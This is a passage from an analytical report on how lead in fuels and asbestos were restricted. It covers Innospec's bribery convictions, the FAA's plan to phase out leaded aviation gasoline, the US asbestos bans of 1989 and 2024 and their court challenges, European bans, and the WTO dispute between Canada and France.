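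British courts also convicted four executives. Dennis Kerrison, chief executive until 2005, received four years in prison, which a court later cut to three. His successor, Paul Jennings, received two years, and Miltiades Papachristos, a scientist, received 18 months. David Turner, the sales director, testified for the prosecution and received a suspended sentence. According to *Supersize me* (2014), a post on the website of the lawyers Barry Vitou and Richard Kovalevsky, the judge found that Indonesia's delay in moving to unleaded fuel was "a direct consequence of the actions of the company", though he accepted that no country could switch overnight.

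The courts' findings cover two countries, so bribery cannot explain why more than a hundred countries were still using leaded gasoline. But the cases are evidence that demand alone did not keep the fuel in use. Innospec had no major rival selling the same additive, so the main threats to its sales were phase-outs and substitutes, and it paid officials to hinder both.

### The UN partnership and its benefit estimate

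In 2002 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, a voluntary alliance of governments, companies and nonprofit groups. It had no power to ban leaded gasoline, so it relied on persuasion and technical advice, the kind of help that EPA's guide suggested many governments needed. By 2016 North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling the fuel, and only a handful of countries still sold it, including Iraq, Yemen and Algeria. It is hard to say how much the partnership sped up the phase-out, because many governments had decided to remove lead before it existed.

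When Algeria used up its stocks, UNEP said the end of leaded gasoline was saving the world $2.44 trillion a year and preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths (Michigan Public, 2021). The dollar figure came from a 2010 study led by scientists at California State University, Northridge. It consisted mainly of the economic benefits of better health, lower medical costs and less crime, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*.

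The figure is best treated as rough, because it equals nearly 4 percent of world economic output in 2010, a huge effect for one fuel additive, and researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in crime came from removing lead. It also covers the whole global phase-out, including countries that had finished long before 2002, so it does not measure the effect of the partnership or of Algeria's exit.

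### Why airplanes are harder to switch

About 175,000 airplanes and helicopters with spark-ignition piston engines are active in the United States. Most use 100LL ("low lead"), a 100-octane gasoline, and they burned about 180 million gallons of it in 2023. Both figures come from the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, published in July 2026.

The lead in aviation gasoline is as poisonous as the lead once added to gasoline for cars. In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft engines met nearly the same legal test of danger to public health that it had applied to lead from cars. The total harm is much smaller because aircraft use far less gasoline than road vehicles, which burn well over 100 billion gallons a year in the United States. Most of the concern is about people who live near airports.

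High-performance aircraft engines need 100-octane fuel to avoid knocking at full power. An unleaded 94-octane fuel called UL94 has been on sale for years, and its maker, Swift Fuels, says more than 70 percent of the piston-engine fleet can use it. That is a share of aircraft, not of fuel used, and it excludes the engines that need the highest octane.

A new fuel also needs legal approval for each type of aircraft and engine. The traditional route is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to a design that FAA has already certified. One certificate can cover many models, but owners usually have to buy it from the fuel's maker. A 2018 law created a second route, fleet authorization, in which FAA leads the testing and approves a fuel for many models without these certificates. Under either route, the owner of an ordinary certified airplane must have a mechanic change the label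 by the fuel tank, update the flight manual and record the work. Some airplanes may also need new parts.

Three companies or partnerships are developing 100-octane unleaded fuels. The table gives their status in summer 2026.

| Fuel | Developer | FAA approval | Industry standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | All spark-ignition engines and nearly all airplanes in FAA's database; helicopters pending | None; GAMI has its own specification |
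| 100R | Swift Fuels | More than 1,000 piston engines and corresponding airplanes; wider approval pending | Production standard, 2025 |
| UL100 | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Expected in spring 2027 | Test-fuel standard, 2025 |

Pilots can mix G100UL or 100R with leaded fuel in the tank, and UL100's developers are seeking approval for pilots to do the same with their fuel. Mixing the unleaded fuels with one another may not be safe. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that GAMI considered its fuel safe to mix with Swift's in aircraft certified for both, while Swift advised against it. By July, according to the FAA, none of the developers supported mixing the unleaded fuels. Many airports can offer only one kind of aviation gasoline, so if neighboring airports chose fuels that could not be mixed, a pilot who landed with a half-full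 tank might be unable to refuel safely.

### The law that keeps leaded fuel on sale

In 2024 Congress told the FAA to work toward ending the use of leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030. The same law bars airports that receive federal grants from restricting the leaded fuel 100LL if it was available there at any time in 2022. The rule lasts until December 31, 2030, or until a qualifying unleaded replacement goes on sale at the airport, whichever comes first. To qualify, the replacement must have FAA authorization for nearly all piston aircraft and engines, and must meet an industry consensus standard or another standard the FAA finds appropriate. An airport that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day. In Alaska, where many communities depend on small airplanes, the protection for leaded fuel can last until the end of 2032.

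In 1973 EPA required gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline. The 2024 law instead protects leaded aviation fuel and lets airports decide whether to sell an unleaded one. The rule has a safety purpose, since a pilot who cannot find a suitable fuel might be stranded or fill up with the wrong one. But it also prevents airports from replacing leaded fuel with unleaded UL94, as Reid-Hillview and San Martin in California had done by July 2024.

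The law did not itself ban leaded aviation gasoline after 2030. The FAA acknowledges that ending its use will take federal regulations, which EPA's 2023 finding requires. California has passed a ban on sales starting January 1, 2031. Colorado offers tax credits to aircraft owners and grants to airports that switch to unleaded fuel. Bills for earlier bans failed in New Mexico and Washington in 2023, according to the National Academies.

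### What FAA has decided, and what it has put off

The FAA divides the transition into four phases. In the first, it expects to finish approving the three fuels by spring 2027 and to test how they compare and whether they mix. In the second, which should end in mid-to-late 2028, airports and pilots gain experience with the new fuels while leaded fuel remains on sale. The third phase moves the country except Alaska to unleaded fuel by the end of 2030, and the fourth does the same for Alaska by the end of 2032.

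Only the first phase has a detailed plan. The FAA intends to publish a second version of the plan in late 2027 with schedules for the remaining phases, and to start writing the regulations during the second phase. AIN's *FAA Releases Plan for Smooth and Safe Transition to Unleaded Avgas* (2026) notes that the 2030 deadline may move to a later date.

The FAA does not yet know which airplanes will need new parts, what the work will cost or who will pay. It is leaving the choice of fuel to the market, but is considering whether to allow only fuels with an industry consensus standard. That rule would exclude G100UL unless GAMI obtained one. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, points out that the FAA still has not defined how much unleaded fuel must be available, and at how many airports, before leaded fuel can be phased out.

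The schedule is tight. The FAA estimates that starting new fuel production can take more than 24 months, so a producer that waited until the end of 2028 to see which fuel was winning might not have enough of it by the end of 2030. The distribution system also holds 9 to 18 months' supply of leaded fuel, which has to be used up.

A loss of supply could end the use of leaded aviation fuel sooner. American refiners depend on a single supplier of the lead additive, which has indicated that it will eventually stop making it. The FAA warns that the alternatives could leave the country reliant on sources such as China.

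### Chemistry or institutions?

The argument that chemistry has kept lead in aviation fuel rests on decades of failed attempts to remove it. The FAA has worked on unleaded aviation fuel since the early 1990s. An industry research group evaluated 279 experimental fuels and tested nearly 80 unleaded blends in engines. A joint program that the FAA set up with industry in 2014 concluded that no feasible unleaded fuel could both meet the 100LL specification and perform well enough in every engine. The FAA has now ruled out a drop-in replacement, meaning a fuel that could take the place of 100LL without new approvals.

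That conclusion follows partly from the definition, because the specification for 100LL includes lead and an unleaded fuel fails it however well it performs. But there are also practical difficulties. In 2024 the airplane maker Cirrus warned that G100UL could degrade the sealant in fuel tanks, and a California mechanic found that the fuel damaged paint and made some rubber seals swell. GAMI recommends replacing such seals with ones made of a different material. The FAA says the cause of the sealant problem is hard to determine, because the way workers prepared the tank surfaces may also matter.

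Those who blame institutions can point to G100UL. The FAA approved the fuel for a wide range of aircraft in September 2022, according to its *Building an Unleaded Future by 2030*, but nearly four years later only four airports sold it. Approval had not settled whether fuel companies, airports and insurers would accept it. The certificate route does not require a fuel to match 100LL's performance and does not examine whether the fuel suits the pumps, trucks and storage tanks it passes through. Without an industry consensus standard, sellers worry about who would be liable for an accident, and aircraft owners worry about their warranties.

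FAA also describes a standoff between aircraft owners and airports that a better fuel formula would not resolve. Owners have little reason to alter their airplanes for a fuel they may not be able to find, so few customers can use it and airports have little reason to stock it. A binding date could end the standoff, but FAA has not begun the rulemaking to set one.

UL94 is a partial test because it suits many existing airplanes and already has an industry standard. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego introduced it in November 2024. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that over two years the airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel and just over 24 gallons of UL94. Some of the airplanes there probably needed higher octane, but it is hard to believe that almost all of them did. At airports that sold both fuels in July 2024, UL94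 averaged 68 cents more a gallon. While leaded fuel remains on sale, an owner who switches usually has to pay more and get approval to use unleaded fuel, and the benefit goes mostly to other people.

The most demanding aircraft engines still use leaded fuel mainly because it is chemically difficult to make an unleaded fuel that works in them. Chemistry matters much less for the many other engines that use it. Gas stations could sell leaded and unleaded gasoline side by side, but an airport with a single tank cannot easily do that, so other aircraft also end up using the leaded fuel that the most demanding engines need.

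### What the comparison shows about substitutes

The contrast between road and aviation fuel supports the idea that a good substitute helps a restriction succeed. Both fuels contained the same additive in the same country, with similar evidence of harm. Cars switched to unleaded fuel when refiners could replace lead cheaply, but the 1990 ban did not cover aircraft, which had no such simple replacement.

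The aviation case also shows that a substitute that works in a laboratory or an engine must still be approved, insured, delivered, stored and available where customers need it. For road fuel, carmakers and EPA's rules took care of much of this. How much is lost by giving up leaded aviation fuel will therefore depend partly on decisions that FAA, airports and insurers have yet to make. Aircraft owners may lose little if one fuel serves everyone, but they could lose much more if several incompatible fuels divide the market, even though the available chemistry would be the same.

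Comparing cars with aircraft cannot show how much the availability of a substitute for lead mattered, because other conditions differed too. Carmakers wanted lead removed from gasoline because it damages catalytic converters, but aircraft makers have had no such reason. The market for aviation gasoline is tiny, so inventors of a replacement have less to gain. An engine failure is also far more dangerous in the air than on the road, so regulators and manufacturers are slower to accept a new fuel.

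Congress banned lead in fuels where it was easy to replace but exempted aviation fuel, where replacing it was hard. Because the United States has not yet imposed a national ban on leaded aviation fuel, its continued use is not an example of a restriction that failed.

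## Asbestos in the United States: the ban struck down in 1991 and the ban that survived in 2026

EPA banned asbestos in 1989 and again in 2024. The 1989 rule was supposed to end nearly all uses by 1997, but in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of it. In 1989 some users of asbestos lacked an easy replacement, as owners of high-performance airplanes still do for leaded fuel, while others could already switch. By 2024 almost all of them had switched. The 2024 rule covered the few uses that remained, and in November 2026 the same court dismissed every challenge to it.

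### What asbestos does to the body

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, flexible fibers. The fibers resist heat and most chemicals, and manufacturers can weave them or mix them into cement. Manufacturers used them in insulation, roofing, water pipes, fireproof clothing and brake linings. *Courts as Policymakers*, by Thiam, Jones and colleagues, also lists garden products and children's toys. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only type with significant commercial use in this century.

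Cutting, sanding or wearing down these products releases dust containing asbestos fibers. The thinnest fibers reach deep into the lungs, where the body cannot dissolve or remove them all, and they cause inflammation for years. This can lead to lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs that makes breathing difficult) and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that rarely has any cause other than asbestos). These diseases usually appear decades after a person first breathes the dust.

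British doctors described and named asbestosis in the 1920s, and Taenzer dates the first American policy on asbestos exposure to 1938. The evidence on cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 deaths from lung cancer among 113 long-serving men at a British asbestos factory, when he expected about one. Five years later, doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, almost all in people who had lived or worked near asbestos mines. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and two colleagues published a study of 632 American insulation workers, of whom 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with a normal number of between six and seven.

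By the mid-1960s, researchers had stronger evidence against asbestos than EPA had against lead in gasoline when it first restricted lead in 1973. They still disagreed about how much dust was dangerous and whether chrysotile was less harmful than other types, but nobody could reasonably doubt that asbestos was killing the people who worked with it. American consumption nevertheless kept rising until it reached a record 803,000 metric tons in 1973.

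### The three-stage ban of 1989

EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering restricting asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a 1976 law on industrial chemicals. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. The final rule, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), was based on 45,000 pages of analysis, testimony and comments. It set three deadlines for companies to stop making and importing asbestos products.

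| Stage | Deadline | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 1990 | Roofing and flooring felt, floor tile, cement sheet, clothing |
| 2 | August 1993 | Most gaskets, clutch and transmission parts, brakes for new vehicles |
| 3 | August 1996 | Cement pipe and shingles, paper products, roof coatings, replacement brakes |

Sellers had at least another year to clear their stocks. EPA chose the stages based on how dangerous each product was and how soon a substitute would be ready. It left out a few uses, such as rocket engines, for which it knew of no affordable substitute. None of the stages covered the asbestos diaphragms in chlorine plants, which later became the last large use of asbestos in the country.

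EPA expected the rule to cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, giving them less weight than present ones. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the cost per life varied widely between products, and the rule's opponents used this against it.

### Why the court vacated it

TSCA required EPA to control unreasonable risks "using the least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. It listed the agency's options, from a total ban down to warning labels and recordkeeping. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit interpreted the law to mean that EPA had to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if too much risk remained.

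A ban was the most burdensome option, so EPA had to show that nothing milder would work. It had not done so. It had compared adding no new rules with eliminating asbestos, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had rejected labels and tighter workplace limits without estimating how many lives they would save, because it believed that no exposure was free of risk. The judges answered that Congress had not required EPA to eliminate all risk.

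They also objected to the cost of saving each life. The table gives EPA's own estimates for some of the products.

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost (millions of dollars) | Cost per life (millions of dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Cement shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |

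EPA counted the lives saved over only 13 years, through 2000, which made the ban look worse because asbestos diseases take decades to appear. It argued that the lives saved later would justify the high costs, but the judges refused to let those lives outweigh the estimated costs because EPA had not estimated how many there would be. EPA also made the ban look better by basing the discount for each life on the year a worker breathed the dust instead of the year the worker would have fallen ill. At a discount rate of 3 percent, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as saving about 0.4 of a life today, but EPA's method gave it nearly full weight. Because of these two choices, the table is a poor guide to what the ban would have cost per life. In *Unreasonable Risk*, a history of the failed ban, Rothschild (2022) argues that scholars should pay more attention to how assumptions like these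 shape decisions to regulate, whatever formal method an agency uses.

The third problem was that EPA had not examined the dangers of the substitutes. Older cars had brakes designed to use asbestos, and a study commissioned by EPA did not establish whether non-asbestos replacements would be as safe. If they stopped cars less well, the ban might cause more deaths on the road than it prevented in workshops. The most likely replacement for asbestos-cement pipe was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might be as risky for workers as making asbestos pipe. The judges said that EPA had to weigh credible evidence of danger once opponents had produced it, though it did not have to test every possible substitute.

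EPA argued that banning products with no substitute would lead companies to invent one. In that case, demand for the products could help the ban hold. The judges agreed that a ban can lead to great innovation, but said that EPA needed a stronger case for banning a product that nothing could yet replace. EPA could grant exemptions if inventors failed, but only in very limited circumstances, and a company would have to prove that it deserved one.

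EPA's case was stronger for some products than for others, depending on the substitutes. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and the judges said they might have upheld the ban on asbestos in new cars if EPA had first considered milder rules. They were much more critical of the bans on replacement brakes and pipe. They left in place the ban on new uses of asbestos and on five products that nobody in the country was making or importing when EPA issued the rule. Those products, flooring felt and four kinds of paper or board, had no current demand.

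The court sent the rule back to EPA for more analysis without deciding that asbestos was safe. It rejected the industry's complaint that EPA should have treated chrysotile as less dangerous than other types. EPA never reissued the rule. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency did not try again to use TSCA to ban a chemical already on the market until after Congress changed the law.

### How asbestos became unprofitable

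The 1991 decision let companies keep selling most asbestos products, but it did not revive the market. Flanagan (2026), in *Asbestos*, the U.S. Geological Survey's annual summary, reports that the country has used no more than 500 tons of raw fiber in any year since 2018. The estimate for 2025 is 50 tons, all from stockpiles. By 2000, almost no new cars sold in the United States had asbestos in their brakes. The last American asbestos producer closed in 2002, which Flanagan (2024), in *Asbestos*, links to a decline in use associated with health and liability issues.

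The liability began with insulation workers like those in Selikoff's study. American workers made ill by their jobs can usually claim limited benefits from their employer's insurance, but cannot sue the employer. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas for more than thirty years, instead sued the manufacturers of the insulation. He died of mesothelioma before the trial. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict for his widow in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, holding that manufacturers must know the dangers an expert in their field would know and must warn workers about them. The medical studies had given government a reason to act, and now any sick worker's lawyer could also use them in court.

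The number of lawsuits grew for the next thirty years. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing more than 16,000 lawsuits. By 2003 more than 600,000 people had brought claims against at least 8,400 businesses, many of which had never mined or made asbestos but had used it in their products or buildings. A company that goes bankrupt because of asbestos claims can set up a trust to pay present and future victims. Wikipedia's *Asbestos and the law (United States)* counts at least 56 such trusts by 2011, and the largest 26 had paid about 2.4 million claims. Workers could often claim from several trusts because they had handled several companies' products.

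Liability is a weak deterrent when the harm takes decades to appear. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from asbestos pipe and expects each year's sales to lead to $1.5 million in claims 30 years later. At 5 percent interest, it needs to set aside only about $350,000 of each year's earnings to pay those claims, so the sales are still profitable. Its managers will also probably have retired before anyone sues. This helps explain why the early medical evidence did so little to restrain the industry.

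In the 1970s and 1980s, asbestos manufacturers faced claims from decades of earlier sales all at once. Leaving the business would not have spared them these claims, because workers had already breathed the dust. But managers, lenders, customers and insurers could now see how much claims from further sales might cost. Insurers had sold manufacturers general policies that covered asbestos claims without foreseeing how many there would be, and by the mid-1980s they were excluding asbestos from new policies. A company that kept selling asbestos would have to pay any future victims itself.

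Regulation also contributed to the decline. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made asbestos more expensive to work with by cutting the limit in workplace air from 12 fibers per cubic centimeter in 1971 to 0.2 by the time of the 1991 decision. Companies had also known since 1979 that EPA might ban asbestos, and the ban was law for two years, so some must have started replacing it in advance. The figures do not distinguish the effects of regulation from those of the lawsuits, but they show that a widely used material can almost disappear from a market without a general ban if selling it becomes costly enough and other materials can replace it.

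Asbestos was unusually easy to sue over because mesothelioma and asbestosis are strong evidence of asbestos exposure, and a worker could often remember whose products he had handled. By contrast, a child whose test scores had suffered from lead in exhaust could not have shown that lead was responsible, let alone which refinery it came from.

### A new law and a narrower ban

In 2016 Congress rewrote TSCA. EPA now decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. If it does, EPA must impose whatever requirements are necessary to remove the unreasonable risk. EPA must still analyze costs and the availability of substitutes when it chooses among those requirements, but Congress removed the phrase "least burdensome." The new law also set deadlines. EPA put asbestos among the first ten chemicals for review, and *Deregulating Safety* gives the timetable as three years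 to evaluate the risk and two more to act on it.

EPA finished the evaluation in December 2020 and the ban in March 2024. By then the only American industry still buying raw asbestos was the one that makes chlorine and caustic soda, a chemical used in products such as soap and paper. Its plants run an electric current through salt water. In many older plants, a diaphragm made mostly of chrysotile keeps the chlorine and the caustic soda from reacting with each other. The diaphragms last one to three years. *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2020) reports that eleven plants still used them. By 2024 eight did, with about a third of the country's capacity.

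Converting the eight plants would take an investment of $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion, according to EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). The estimated net cost was far smaller because the companies would probably have converted the plants anyway over the coming decades, so the rule mostly made them spend the money sooner. For example, spending $100 million now instead of in 15 years costs about $36 million in today's money at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about $64 million at 7 percent. Some plants would also save electricity or make a purer caustic soda that sells for more. EPA's estimates for the industry ranged from a cost of $7 million a year to a saving of $1 million a year at 3 percent, and from a cost of $34 million to $43 million a year at 7 percent.

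EPA valued the ban's measured health benefit at only about $6,000 a year, because few people still worked with asbestos. That figure counts only the cancers EPA could estimate and leaves out asbestosis and several groups of exposed workers. Cleaner electricity could also add benefits worth millions of dollars a year. Even so, the ban would have been very hard to defend under the 1991 test. The change in the law may therefore have mattered as much as the fall in demand, since it let EPA ban asbestos without showing that the lives saved were worth the cost.

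EPA had first proposed giving the chlorine plants two years. Companies objected that they could not convert in that time, and state and local officials worried about chlorine for treating drinking water. The final deadlines, which are in the eCFR's *Manufacturing, processing, distribution in commerce and commercial use of chrysotile asbestos diaphragms* (2026), the online edition of federal regulations, depend on how many plants a company is converting:

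- Nobody may import asbestos for diaphragms after May 28, 2024.
- Most plants must stop using it by May 28, 2029.
- A company converting several plants to membranes, a newer technology, must finish the first by 2029 but may run up to two others on asbestos until May 2032.
- A company converting more than two may keep the last one on asbestos until May 2036.

AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that EPA expected five plants to change to asbestos-free diaphragms within five years and three to change to membranes over five to twelve years. The extra time compensated the firms with the most to convert. The immediate import ban had little effect on the three companies, because they had all stopped importing asbestos already and had enough in stock to last until they converted.

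The rule also covers the few remaining products that contain asbestos. Importers were bringing in about 1,800 sets of asbestos brakes a year, 0.002 percent of the replacement brake market, and the alternatives cost about $5 more per brake. Replacement brakes had been one of the hardest parts of the 1989 ban to justify. Sheet gaskets, which seal joints in chemical plants, have later deadlines, and the last permitted use, in the disposal of nuclear materials, ends in 2037.

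### The attempts to undo it

In June 2025 the Trump administration told the Fifth Circuit, where lawsuits over the rule were pending, that it would reconsider the ban over about 30 months. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal* reports that EPA was considering allowing chlorine plants to import and use asbestos again, and chemical plants to install new asbestos gaskets again. The administration dropped the plan three weeks later. *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* (Borst, 2025) notes that Lynn Dekleva, the official who signed the new filing, had previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association. Dekleva wrote that EPA would instead consider issuing guidance on protecting workers. The plan had drawn public criticism, but the filing does not show whether that led the agency to drop it.

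The lawsuits continued, with the council and three state associations arguing that the ban went too far, and health groups and unions arguing that it did not go far enough. The trade associations defended parts of the rule against the health groups and unions, and the council had supported giving companies up to 12 years.

The industry's case weakened in May 2026. Olin, a chlorine producer and the only company that had sued in its own name, withdrew on May 6. Two weeks later the associations dropped their claim that EPA had exaggerated the risk by assuming the worst conditions. They explained in the American Chemistry Council's *Industry Petitioners' Notice of Withdrawal of Issue* (2026) that the deadlines for limiting workers' exposure had passed and that their members had already taken measures to comply. The limit is 0.005 fibers per cubic centimeter, a fortieth of OSHA's limit in 1991.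 The associations kept two other claims: that EPA should have referred the matter to OSHA, and that it had gone further than necessary and had not considered any real alternative to a ban. The second claim was much like the argument that won in 1991.

The judges never decided whether those claims were right. At the June 1 hearing, they asked almost entirely about standing (Borst, 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*). To have standing, challengers must show that the rule has harmed a particular person or company, or is about to, and that a ruling could fix this. EPA had not raised the issue, but the judges had done so themselves a few days before the hearing.

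On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the remaining challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because none of the challengers had shown standing. The trade associations addressed standing in one sentence of their opening argument and did not name a member that the rule would harm. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the decision, adds that showing Occidental Chemical belonged to the council while EPA was writing the rule did not prove it was a member when the council sued. The steelworkers' union described thousands of workers who handled gaskets but did not name one. The firefighters and health groups could show only that their members might face a higher risk.

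The asbestos rule might have lost to a stronger challenger. On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, another panel of the Fifth Circuit vacated a similar rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, along with EPA's finding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson 2026) reports that the judges found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence. Four months earlier, the associations had dropped a broadly similar claim against the asbestos rule. They cannot easily file a new challenge, because TSCA requires challengers to go to court within 60 days after EPA issues a rule.

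The 2024 ban has survived one government attempt to relax it and one lawsuit that could have voided it, but its hardest deadlines have not arrived. Chlorine plants can use their stockpiles until at least 2029, and a later administration could try to extend that date. So far, companies have had to comply only with the import ban, the exposure limits and some of the product bans.

### The demand left in 1989 and in 2024

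The 1989 rule covered more than two dozen kinds of product, many of them used in ordinary buildings and cars, while the 2024 rule covered eight chlorine plants, some gaskets and a few imported vehicle and oilfield parts. In 2024 the country used 115 tons of raw asbestos, less than 0.02 percent of what it used in 1973.

The cost estimates differ less than this suggests. At a 3 percent discount rate, the highest 2024 estimate for the chlorine industry, $7 million a year for 35 years, has a present value of about $150 million. EPA's 1989 estimate was $450 million to $800 million, when a dollar bought more than twice as much. But at 7 percent, the highest 2024 estimate comes to about $560 million, because the higher rate makes replacing a working plant early more expensive.

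The first ban failed because of gaps in EPA's analysis, and the second survived because its opponents did not show that they had a right to sue. Congress had also changed the legal test in between. The outcomes appear to support the weak form of the claim that demand defeats restrictions, since the first ban threatened a large market and the second threatened what remained of it, but demand probably influenced them indirectly. By 2024, companies had been selling safe brakes and affordable pipe for years, so EPA no longer had to guess whether these would appear, and few firms had much reason to fight the ban.

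A company that made asbestos-cement pipe in 1989 would have had to give up its product, but the chlorine companies only have to replace their equipment. They can go on selling chlorine and caustic soda after the last asbestos diaphragm is gone.

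## Asbestos bans in Europe and the countries that still mine it

By the time EPA banned chrysotile asbestos in 2024, Americans had almost stopped using it. Several European countries banned asbestos decades earlier, while builders were still buying large amounts of it, and in 1999 the European Union (EU) adopted a ban for all its members. Canada, which mined asbestos mainly for export, challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and lost. It later stopped mining asbestos and banned it. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil were still mining asbestos in 2025, largely for roofs and pipes in Asia.

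### From Denmark to the whole EU

Denmark banned asbestos insulation in 1972. Sweden banned crocidolite, or blue asbestos, in 1975 and most asbestos cement a year later. In 1980 Denmark extended its ban to nearly all uses, but exempted asbestos-cement roofing, the largest use, until later in the decade. Iceland and Norway adopted general bans in 1983 and 1984, also with exceptions.

The EU and its predecessor also began with the most dangerous and most easily replaced uses. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Directive 1999/77/EC* (1999) lists the steps. A 1983 law banned crocidolite, with up to three exceptions, and required warning labels on other asbestos products. A 1985 law banned all asbestos in toys, paints, sprayed materials and a few other products. In 1991 the ban expanded to every type of asbestos except chrysotile, which was banned in 14 categories of product.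 Germany, Italy, France and others went further on their own, and by 1999 most members had a national ban, though Spain, Portugal and Greece did not.

In September 1998 the European Commission's scientific advisers confirmed that safer substitutes existed for almost every use of chrysotile, according to edie's *European Commission bans white asbestos*. The 1999 directive gave member states until January 1, 2005 to ban the remaining uses, and barred new ones in the meantime. Owners did not have to remove asbestos already in their buildings. Britain introduced its ban in 1999, more than five years before the deadline. The law firm CMS (1999) lists exceptions for some brake linings, for aircraft parts needed for safety, and for clothing that protects workers handling material at 500°C or more.

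EPA's 1989 rule also had stages, but EPA put them all into one decision, so a single lawsuit undid most of the easy bans along with the hard ones. The Europeans passed a separate law for each step. By the time they reached the uses that were hardest to ban, manufacturers had been selling replacements for years and few member states still had an asbestos industry to protect.

### The exemption for chlorine plants

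The directive let member states exempt the asbestos diaphragms in existing chlorine plants. The Commission's reasons were that workers' exposure was extremely low and that companies needed more time to develop a safe alternative. The exemption would last until a plant reached the end of its life or a suitable substitute became available, whichever came first.

That left room for argument about what was suitable, and plant owners had an incentive to argue that nothing was. The Commission had to review the exemption before 2008, and it remained in place afterward. In January 2013 the Commission asked the European Chemicals Agency to report on the risks, the alternatives and the economic effects of a ban (Bieńkowska, 2014, *Answer given by Ms Bieńkowska on behalf of the Commission*). The European Commission (2016) then set a final date of July 1, 2025, for the exemption. The main plant still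 using the diaphragms was Dow's at Stade, Germany.

The exemption therefore lasted twenty years past the general deadline. It did little harm to health, because few people worked with the diaphragms, and it avoided a fight with the chlorine industry over the ban. But a temporary exemption can last this long when nobody sets an end date.

### Canada's case against the French ban

France banned the manufacture, import and sale of all asbestos from January 1, 1997. It allowed temporary exceptions for chrysotile where no safer substitute would work, and officials had to review the list of exceptions every year. Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1998. If France had lost and refused to change its decree, Canada could have retaliated with tariffs, though the WTO could not strike down the decree itself.

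WTO rules forbid countries from treating imports worse than "like" domestic products. Canada argued that chrysotile was like the fibers that replaced it in cement (polyvinyl alcohol, cellulose and glass). The panel that first heard the case agreed and found that France was discriminating against Canadian asbestos, but it upheld the ban under an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. Both sides appealed.

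The WTO's appeal report, *European Communities* (2001), rejected the panel's finding that the fibers were alike. The appeal judges said the panel should have considered that chrysotile causes cancer. They also noted that Canada had offered no evidence about whether customers saw the products as interchangeable, because Canada considered customers' preferences irrelevant. One of the three judges would have gone further and ruled that a deadly fiber is not like a safer one, whatever customers think.

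The rest of the case was about whether France needed a ban. Canada said that the danger came from crumbly old insulation containing other types of asbestos. Cement binds chrysotile fibers tightly, so Canada argued that people could work with chrysotile cement safely if they took the right precautions, an approach known as controlled use. It said France could require those precautions and let the trade continue.

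All four scientists the panel consulted rejected the claim that chrysotile cement was safe. The panel also found that nobody had shown controlled use to work in general, and that workers could face a significant risk even where it was applied carefully. The panel especially doubted that controlled use would work for building workers and people doing home repairs, the main users of asbestos cement. Nobody supervises homeowners when they saw roof sheets, whereas a factory can install ventilation and measure the dust.

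The appeal judges added that each country may choose how much protection it wants. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, so a rule that let some of the risk continue was not a real alternative.

Canada also argued that scientists did not yet understand the risks of the substitutes, so France might be replacing one danger with another. The judges answered that the evidence suggested the substitutes were less risky, and that a country may ban a very risky product while allowing a less risky one. When Canada objected that the panel should have quantified the risk from chrysotile cement, the judges said that WTO rules did not require it to.

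EPA had lost on very similar points in the Fifth Circuit ten years earlier. The evidence on substitutes had improved by 2001, but the difference in law mattered at least as much. WTO rules let France choose to eliminate the risk, while EPA had to choose the least burdensome rule that would reduce it enough.

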